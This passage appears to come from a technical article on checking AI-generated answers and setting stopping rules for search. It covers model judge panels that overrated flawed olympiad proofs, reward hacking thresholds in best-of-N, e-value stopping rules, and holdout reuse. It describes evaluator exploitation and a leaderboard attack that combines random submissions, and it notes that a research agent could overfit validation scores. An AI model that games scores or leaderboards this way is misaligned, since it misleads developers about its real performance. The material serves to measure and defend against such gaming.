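Using two different judges probably helped more than taking sixteen votes from one judge would have. The judge trained on example proofs accepted eight wrong proofs, each in all eight of its votes. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of those, but the general release rejected only two. The expected number for the general release was five or six if its errors were independent of the first judge's, so it shared more of the first judge's errors.

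The panel still accepted two proofs that did not deserve full marks. One had only a minor gap, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a false conclusion. All three versions of the model gave both proofs full marks in every one of their 24 judgments, so a stricter vote among them would not have rejected either proof.

Even a false acceptance rate of 1.1% can matter in a search this large. Suppose a pool held 10 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones as convincing as those in the audit. If verdicts were independent and followed the measured rates, the system would accept at least one correct proof 87% of the time and at least one wrong proof 67% of the time. The search's full pool was presumably easier to judge than the audited proofs, because so many of those were convincing.

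### Thirty points or thirty-two

At the competition, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It accepted proofs of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the official graders gave all four full marks. It never accepted a proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6, and its best attempts at those earned one point each.

The system's own scores suggested a total of about 32, as did those of a jury of models from three other companies that graded the proofs afterwards. Both had overrated the same two proofs. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the error was probably a blind spot common to model-based graders, not noise in one of them. This also weakens the audit, because the jury decided which proofs counted as correct. If the system and the jury both missed a flaw in a proof, the audit would have counted the system's acceptance of it as correct.

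The official result supports the strict stopping rule more than it supports the scores, because the two-point overestimate came entirely from proofs that failed the 16-vote rule. A rule that stopped at a high average score might have ended the search on one of those bad proofs. However, four correct acceptances are too few to establish that the 16-vote rule has a low error rate.

Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the 4.5-hour deadline. The system produced a new solution to Problem 6 in the eighth round, after almost eight and a half hours. It didn't accept this one either, but scored it higher than the version it had submitted. Independent mathematicians, grading unofficially and without the official marking scheme, gave the new solution four points out of seven, which would have raised the total to 33. Finding it took about 890 more hours of GPU time. Problem 3 did not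 improve. If the judges had accepted the one-point attempt at Problem 6 in the second round, the system would never have reached the better one.

### What votes reveal without labels

If judges' errors are independent, their votes alone can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose that half the candidates are correct and that judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether a candidate is correct or not. If judges $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $g_{ij}$ of candidates, then

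$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three judges give three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. For example, if every pair agrees 82% of the time, each judge is right 90% of the time. The equations also allow 10%, so we have to assume the judges do better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that more general methods of this kind find the right accuracies when there is enough unlabelled data.

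The proof requires the judges' errors to be conditionally independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) defines this to mean that, among candidates with the same true label, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely. The condition can fail simply because the judges all find the same candidates harder than others.

Suppose instead that all three judges are wrong together on 10% of candidates, and that on the rest each is independently right 88.7% of the time. Every pattern of votes is exactly as common as before, so every pair still agrees 82% of the time and all three still agree 73% of the time. But each judge is now right only 80% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 86% of the time instead of 99.9%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation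 between judges' errors is a separate unknown, which their individual error rates don't determine.

If we don't assume that the judges err independently, disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of candidates on which they disagree. That share is 18% in both examples, so the judges' error rates average at least 9%. The votes give no useful upper limit on these rates, because judges that always agree could be wrong every time.

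## How few checked examples are enough to set a stopping rule?

Checked examples can put an upper limit on an evaluator's errors, which votes alone cannot do. If a developer checks 300 random candidates and finds no exploits, exploits probably make up less than 1% of the base sampler's output, because at a rate of 1% or more, a sample of 300 would contain no exploits at most 5% of the time.

If exploits get the highest scores, about 300 checked examples with no exploits among them justify only about ten draws. The best number of draws grows with the square root of the flaw's rarity, so justifying 100 draws would take about 30,000 such examples.

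The developer can do much better by checking the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose the evaluator scores 30,000 candidates and the developer checks the top 300. If none of them is an exploit, exploits probably make up less than 1% of the top-scoring 1%, which is less than one in 10,000 of all candidates. The same 300 labels now justify about 100 draws. Exploits with lower scores could still exist, but a long search would seldom choose them.

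### Finding the peak from paired scores

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the hacking threshold, needs candidates with both a score and a true value. The true values can come from people or from a more accurate evaluator that is too slow to use in every search. The method has four steps:

1. Score $M$ candidates and find their true values $r_1, \dots, r_M$.
2. Replace each score with its percentile $u_i$ among the scores.
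3. For a trial value of $N$, calculate
$$R(N) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,(1 + N \ln u_i)\,u_i^{N-1}.$$
4. Find the $N$ at which $R(N)$ is zero, and round it to a whole number.

$R(N)$ estimates how fast the expected true value changes as $N$ grows. It is the earlier equation for the hacking threshold, with an average over checked candidates in place of the integral.

A zero slope can also mark a low point, if the true value falls before it rises. Estimating the whole curve is safer and takes no extra labels. If we rank the $M$ checked candidates from lowest score to highest, best-of-N picks the one at rank $i$ with a probability of about $(i/M)^N - ((i-1)/M)^N$. Averaging the candidates' true values, weighted by these probabilities, gives an estimate of the expected result for every $N$.

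The estimate gets less reliable as $N$ grows because it depends on fewer of the labels. With the weights, $M$ random labels are equivalent to about $M(2N-1)/N^2$ equally weighted ones. For 300 labels, that number is about 131 for best-of-4 and 12 for best-of-50.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a scoring flaw they had built. A Pythia language model with roughly a billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the scores match the true values except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, where better summaries got lower scores. As the number of draws increased, the true value rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak.

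They also used the labels to tune soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ instead of always picking the one with the highest score. With around 50 or more draws, the best $\lambda$ raised the expected true value by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading.

The second experiment used reward models that had learned their flaws from data. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote the answers, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" values. The evaluators were 44-million-parameter Pythia models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, Khalaf and colleagues reversed a random 25% of those comparisons, which made the decline in true value more pronounced.

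Some curves rose and then fell, and HedgeTune's threshold avoided the decline. Others fell from the start, so the best choice was a single draw. A few fell or stayed flat and then rose at high numbers of draws, which is when a zero slope can mislead.

These curves came from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million answers with known true values. The experiment shows that a good stopping point often exists, but it doesn't test how few labels are needed to find it. Both experiments used models far smaller than current ones.

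### Choosing a whole search plan from a pilot

HedgeTune adjusts one number for one model and one evaluator. The SPLIT planner, which Iyengar published in October 2026, also decides which models to draw from, how many judgments to get for each answer, and how strict the check should be. It works from a pilot:

1. Draw 8 to 64 answers to each of a set of calibration tasks, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
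2. Estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers.
3. Use these estimates to predict the success rate of every plan that fits the budget.
4. Adopt the plan with the highest prediction.

The 8 to 64 answers are for each task, so the total number of labels grows with the number of tasks. In the main test on mathematics, the pilot had 32 answers to each of 64 problems, or 2,048 labels per model.

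Iyengar tested the chosen plans on tasks outside the pilot. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate fell below that of the best plan in hindsight.

| Setting | SPLIT | A fixed rule that did badly there |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest model) |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 3.74 (use the most accurate model for its cost) |
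| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 3.84 (always get nine judgments) |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent patches | 0.33 | 2.62 (always require a judge's rating of 50%) |

Across the main tests, SPLIT lost between 0.02 and about 0.8 points. Always using the strongest model did badly on MATH because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one of its answers. SPLIT drew three answers from a small model instead and solved 36% of the problems.

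On the software issues, SPLIT's plan depended on the number of attempts. It did not use the judge for a single attempt, applied a lenient threshold to two attempts, and applied a stricter threshold to four or more. This avoids the harm strict judging does when there is only one attempt.

The lowest losses in the table come from the best of several versions of the planner. On the software issues, a version that assumed the judge was equally reliable on every issue lost 2.36 points. When SPLIT chose between versions automatically, it lost 0.56 points, which is a fairer guide to what a developer could expect.

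The planner can choose well even when its predictions are poor, because it only has to rank the plans. Let $e(c)$ be the predicted success of plan $c$ minus its true success. The chosen plan $\hat c$ has a prediction at least as high as that of the best plan $c^\star$, so

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; e(\hat c) - e(c^\star).$$

An error common to all plans cancels out when the plans are compared. On MATH, the largest prediction error among the plans averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan lost only 0.54 points. A pilot of this size can therefore be enough to choose a plan but still be a poor guide to how often the submitted answers will be right.

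Much of that prediction error comes from having few tasks, so more answers per task would barely reduce it. Iyengar also proves a limit on the loss that depends on the number of tasks. With 70 tasks for calibration, 70 for testing and 13 plans to choose from, the part of the limit due to sampling is already 60 percentage points, too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,000 tasks in each half.

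On CodeContests, a stopping rule that ended work on each task at the first accepted answer matched the fixed plan's success rate with 5% to 25% less computing power. Reallocating the saved computing power to unsolved tasks, and updating the plan after each rejection, raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

Simply using the strongest model was about half a point better than SPLIT when the price per token was the same for all models, or rose only with the square root of their size. SPLIT was also worse than a simple fitted curve at predicting the success of a system that submits the highest-scoring patch, with an average error of 3.3 points compared with 1.6 for the curve. This kind of selection depends on the very highest scores, and a small pilot contains few of those.

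### Measuring the evidence for one candidate

Neither method limits how often a search ends with a wrong answer. Hegazy and colleagues provide such a limit for adaptive search, using complete past runs in which every proposal has a label.

Each new proposal gets an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1% chance of getting an e-value of 100 or more.

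Suppose the log contains $m$ wrong proposals from the same round of earlier runs. The system estimates how many times as common each proposal's recent scores are among correct proposals as among wrong ones. If this ratio is $L$ for the new proposal and $L_1, \dots, L_m$ for the logged failures, the e-value is

$$E = (m+1)\,\frac{L}{L + L_1 + \dots + L_m}.$$

If the new proposal is wrong, it is one of $m+1$ failures. Their shares add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so the new proposal's expected share is $1/(m+1)$ and its e-value averages 1. This is true even if the estimated ratios are inaccurate, provided the method for estimating them treats all $m+1$ proposals alike. Bad estimates make correct proposals harder to recognise, but the limit on errors still holds.

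With 99 logged failures whose ratios average 1, a new proposal with a ratio of 25 gets an e-value of about 20.

The rule accepts the proposal from round $s$ if

$$E_s \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_s\,k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error level the developer will tolerate, $\gamma_s$ is the share of it assigned to round $s$, and $k$ is the number of proposals accepted so far, including the current one. The shares add up to 1 over all rounds. If two proposals each meet the lower threshold for $k=2$, the rule can accept both, even if neither would qualify alone.

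A short calculation shows why this limits errors. A wrong proposal that the rule accepts adds $1/k$ to the share of accepted proposals that are wrong. Its e-value $E_s$ is at least $1/(\alpha\gamma_s k)$, so $1/k$ is at most $\alpha\gamma_s E_s$. For a wrong proposal, $\alpha\gamma_s E_s$ averages at most $\alpha\gamma_s$, and the total over all rounds is at most $\alpha$. The rounds needn't be independent, so the generator may adapt to earlier scores in any way.

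Suppose the tolerated error level is 10%, spread evenly over ten rounds. The first acceptance then needs an e-value of $1/(0.1 \times 0.1)$, or 100. Since an e-value can't exceed $m+1$, the log must contain at least 99 failures for that round.

In practice the rule needs more failures than that, because with only that many, an e-value of 100 would require every logged failure to have a ratio of zero. If the logged failures' ratios average 1, the new proposal needs a ratio of 199 when there are 199 failures, and 111 when there are 999. A verifier that can't separate right from wrong sharply enough to produce such a ratio would never trigger a first acceptance at this level.

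### Tuning the thresholds

These thresholds are often too strict to be useful. If the same 10% level is spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first acceptance needs an e-value of 300. Hegazy and colleagues therefore divide every threshold by a factor $\lambda$, which they choose using a second set of labelled runs.

The loss for each run and each $\lambda$ is the largest share of wrong proposals among those accepted at any point before the search stops. Standard methods for limiting an average loss assume that a more permissive setting never lowers the loss, but here it can. A strict rule might reject a correct proposal in round 5 and stop at a wrong one in round 12, while a more lenient rule would have accepted the correct proposal and stopped in round 5.

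The method goes through the possible values of $\lambda$ from the most permissive to the strictest. It admits a value if each run's worst loss over all the values admitted so far, averaged across the runs, is still at most $\alpha$. The new run belongs in this average too, but its losses are unknown, so the method selects the most permissive $\lambda$ that it would admit whatever those losses turned out to be. If no such value exists, it accepts nothing.

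This sets a minimum number of tuning runs. Even if the rule makes no mistakes on $n$ past runs, the new run could have a loss of 1, so $1/(n+1)$ must be at most $\alpha$. That requires at least 9 runs for a 10% error level, 19 for 5%, and 99 for 1%. With 100 runs and a 10% level, a rule that stops at its first acceptance can stop on a wrong proposal in at most nine of them.

The guarantee for the tuned rule requires only that the old and new runs be interchangeable. A plain score threshold tuned the same way would have the same guarantee. The published experiments compare ways of tuning $\lambda$ but don't test this simpler rule, so it is unclear how much the e-values add.

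The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of tuning runs, and a developer usually has only one set. If the rule stopped wrongly in nine of 100 tuning runs, the sampling error on that 9% is about three percentage points. The true error rate could plausibly be 12%, and it would affect every later search that used the same setting.

Runs in which the rule accepts nothing count as having no errors. If the rule accepts a proposal in only half of its runs, a 10% error level allows up to one in five accepted proposals to be wrong. A developer who needs accepted proposals to be reliable should measure the error rate among them separately.

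### Tests on a drifting score and on proteins

In the simulation where the score gradually comes to reward the wrong target, Hegazy and colleagues used 100 labelled runs for the e-values and 500 for tuning. With a permitted error level of 10%, the tuned rule stopped on a wrong proposal in 8.2% of searches. The untuned rule made far fewer errors because it hardly ever accepted anything. Over 50 rounds, it required an e-value of 500 for a first acceptance, but no e-value could exceed 101.

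The protein experiment was more realistic. Each design needed a supporting structure around a fixed segment of a known protein. In every round, the fast verifier scored 64 combinations of a shape and an amino-acid sequence, and the best-scoring one became that round's proposal. AlphaFold 3 labelled the proposals after the runs had finished. Each of the two generators had 300 runs of 30 rounds, which required 9,000 labels per generator.

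For each run they tested, Hegazy and colleagues used 199 of the other runs for the e-values and 100 for tuning. They tried permitted error levels from 5% to 20% and let the search stop after one, five or ten accepted designs. The share of wrong designs rose with the permitted level but barely depended on how many designs the search returned. The search also returned more designs at higher permitted levels, so the level controlled the trade-off between avoiding errors and finding designs.

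The test runs closely resembled the logged ones. All 300 tasks came from ten benchmark problems, each with 30 different lengths for the surrounding structure, so every test run had at least 29 others in the log that used the same protein segment. The results don't show how the rule would perform on a new segment.

### Checked examples wear out

Labels are most informative the first time a developer uses them. If someone adjusts a stopping rule, measures it on 300 logged runs, and adjusts it again, the later versions will partly fit the quirks of those runs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the common ways people reuse test data without accounting for it.

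An AI research agent faces this problem on a larger scale. It might train 1,000 versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose every version is really 80% accurate, the validation set has 1,000 examples, and the versions make independent errors. The best version will then score about 84%. Real versions tend to fail on the same examples, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

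Adapting to the scores can make the gap much larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. The attacker submits many random sets of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each set kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages.

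With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the vote's apparent advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the vote would appear to be about 61% accurate, but its accuracy on new questions would still be 50% because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. An agent could unintentionally produce the same effect by repeatedly combining changes that raised its validation score.

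People don't always overfit this badly. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a competition on judging photo quality, but the 200 teams averaged only about nine submissions each. A research agent that reads its validation score hundreds of times is in a situation closer to the attacker's.

### Getting more use from the same labels

The labels last longer if the agent learns less from each check. Dwork and colleagues propose a gatekeeper called Thresholdout, which holds the checked examples and answers questions about them. The agent has its own training examples. When it asks how well a candidate performs, Thresholdout does the following:

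1. It compares the candidate's average result on the training examples with its average on the checked ones.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which the agent already knew.
3. Otherwise, it returns the checked average with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

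The agent thus learns something new only when it has overfitted its training examples. To keep $m$ answers within $\tau$ of the truth while allowing $B$ such cases, the number of checked examples has to be on the order of

$$\frac{\ln m}{\tau^2}\,\min\{B, \sqrt{B}\},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of labels, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

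Blum and Hardt offer a simpler method, the Ladder, for an agent that only needs to know its best result so far. The Ladder reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 percentage points, there can be at most about 50 improvements, so even a very long search reveals little about the labels.

The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. No method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance. On the photo competition, the two gave nearly the same ranking.

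A stopping rule can reveal even less about the labels. Suppose an agent proposes candidates one at a time and is told only "continue" until one passes. Every search that reaches the fiftieth candidate has received the same 49 answers, so the agent could have listed all fifty in advance. Checking them one at a time therefore carries no more risk of overfitting to the labels than checking a fixed list. This follows from a general argument by Dwork and colleagues that the risk of overfitting depends on how many different sequences of answers the agent could have received.

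The table compares these options for 1,000 checks, an error of at most 5 percentage points and 95% confidence. I calculated the figures from the published bounds, which cover the worst case.

| What the agent learns from the checks | Labels that guarantee the result |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end, with all candidates fixed in advance | 2,100 |
| Only "continue" until the first pass | 2,100 |
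| Its best score so far, through the Ladder | 350,000 |
| Every score, with new labels for each check | 2.1 million |
| Thresholdout's answers, with a budget of one case of overfitting | 6.9 million |

Thresholdout's guarantee needs more labels here than collecting new ones for every check, and would need fewer only beyond roughly 3,000 checks. The Ladder's results with 4,000 labels suggest that the bounds are pessimistic, but the difference between the second and third rows is still large enough to matter in practice. A developer with a few thousand labels should tell the agent whether to stop without showing it the scores.

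The advantage lasts for one search, because an agent that passes and then starts a new search from the accepted candidate has learned something about the labels. Sharing the labels among many agents causes a similar problem. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A hundred agents that each have their own Ladder and pool what they learn would need about a hundred times as many labels as one agent. A single Ladder for the whole group avoids this, because it reports only improvements on the group's best score.

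### When the generator changes

All these methods assume that future candidates will resemble the checked ones. Replacing the generator breaks that assumption even if the new generator is better, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder for a fixed test to catch.

Suppose the tests pass every correct answer and some wrong ones. An old model is right on 30% of tries, and the tests pass 3% of its wrong answers, so 6.5% of accepted answers are wrong, which is below a permitted level of 10%. A new model is right on 50% of tries, but the tests pass 15% of its wrong answers, so 13% of accepted answers are wrong. The old stopping rule no longer meets its guarantee, even though the new model solves more tasks on its first try.

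Past results can also make a planner too pessimistic. Iyengar used results from 175 software agents to predict how many issues at least one agent in a larger group would solve. When a small pilot contained only the oldest agents, every forecasting method predicted far too few solved issues, because the later agents were much stronger.

A developer can update some of the calibration without labels. If a new model gets higher scores across the board, the developer can recalculate HedgeTune's percentiles from the new scores alone. But the developer can't tell from the scores whether candidates at the 99th percentile are still as good as they were, and the hacking threshold depends on that.

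Hegazy and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the past runs that most resemble the new ones. Such weighting exists for simpler problems, but combining it with their way of tuning $\lambda$ is still an open problem. Weighting also couldn't help with a kind of mistake the old generator never made, since no past run would contain it.

A developer can instead check some of the new model's accepted answers. In the example above, about 110 checked answers are enough to distinguish an error rate of 13% from one of 6.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change. That is far fewer than the 9,000 labels behind each protein stopping rule, but the developer needs a new set each time the generator changes.
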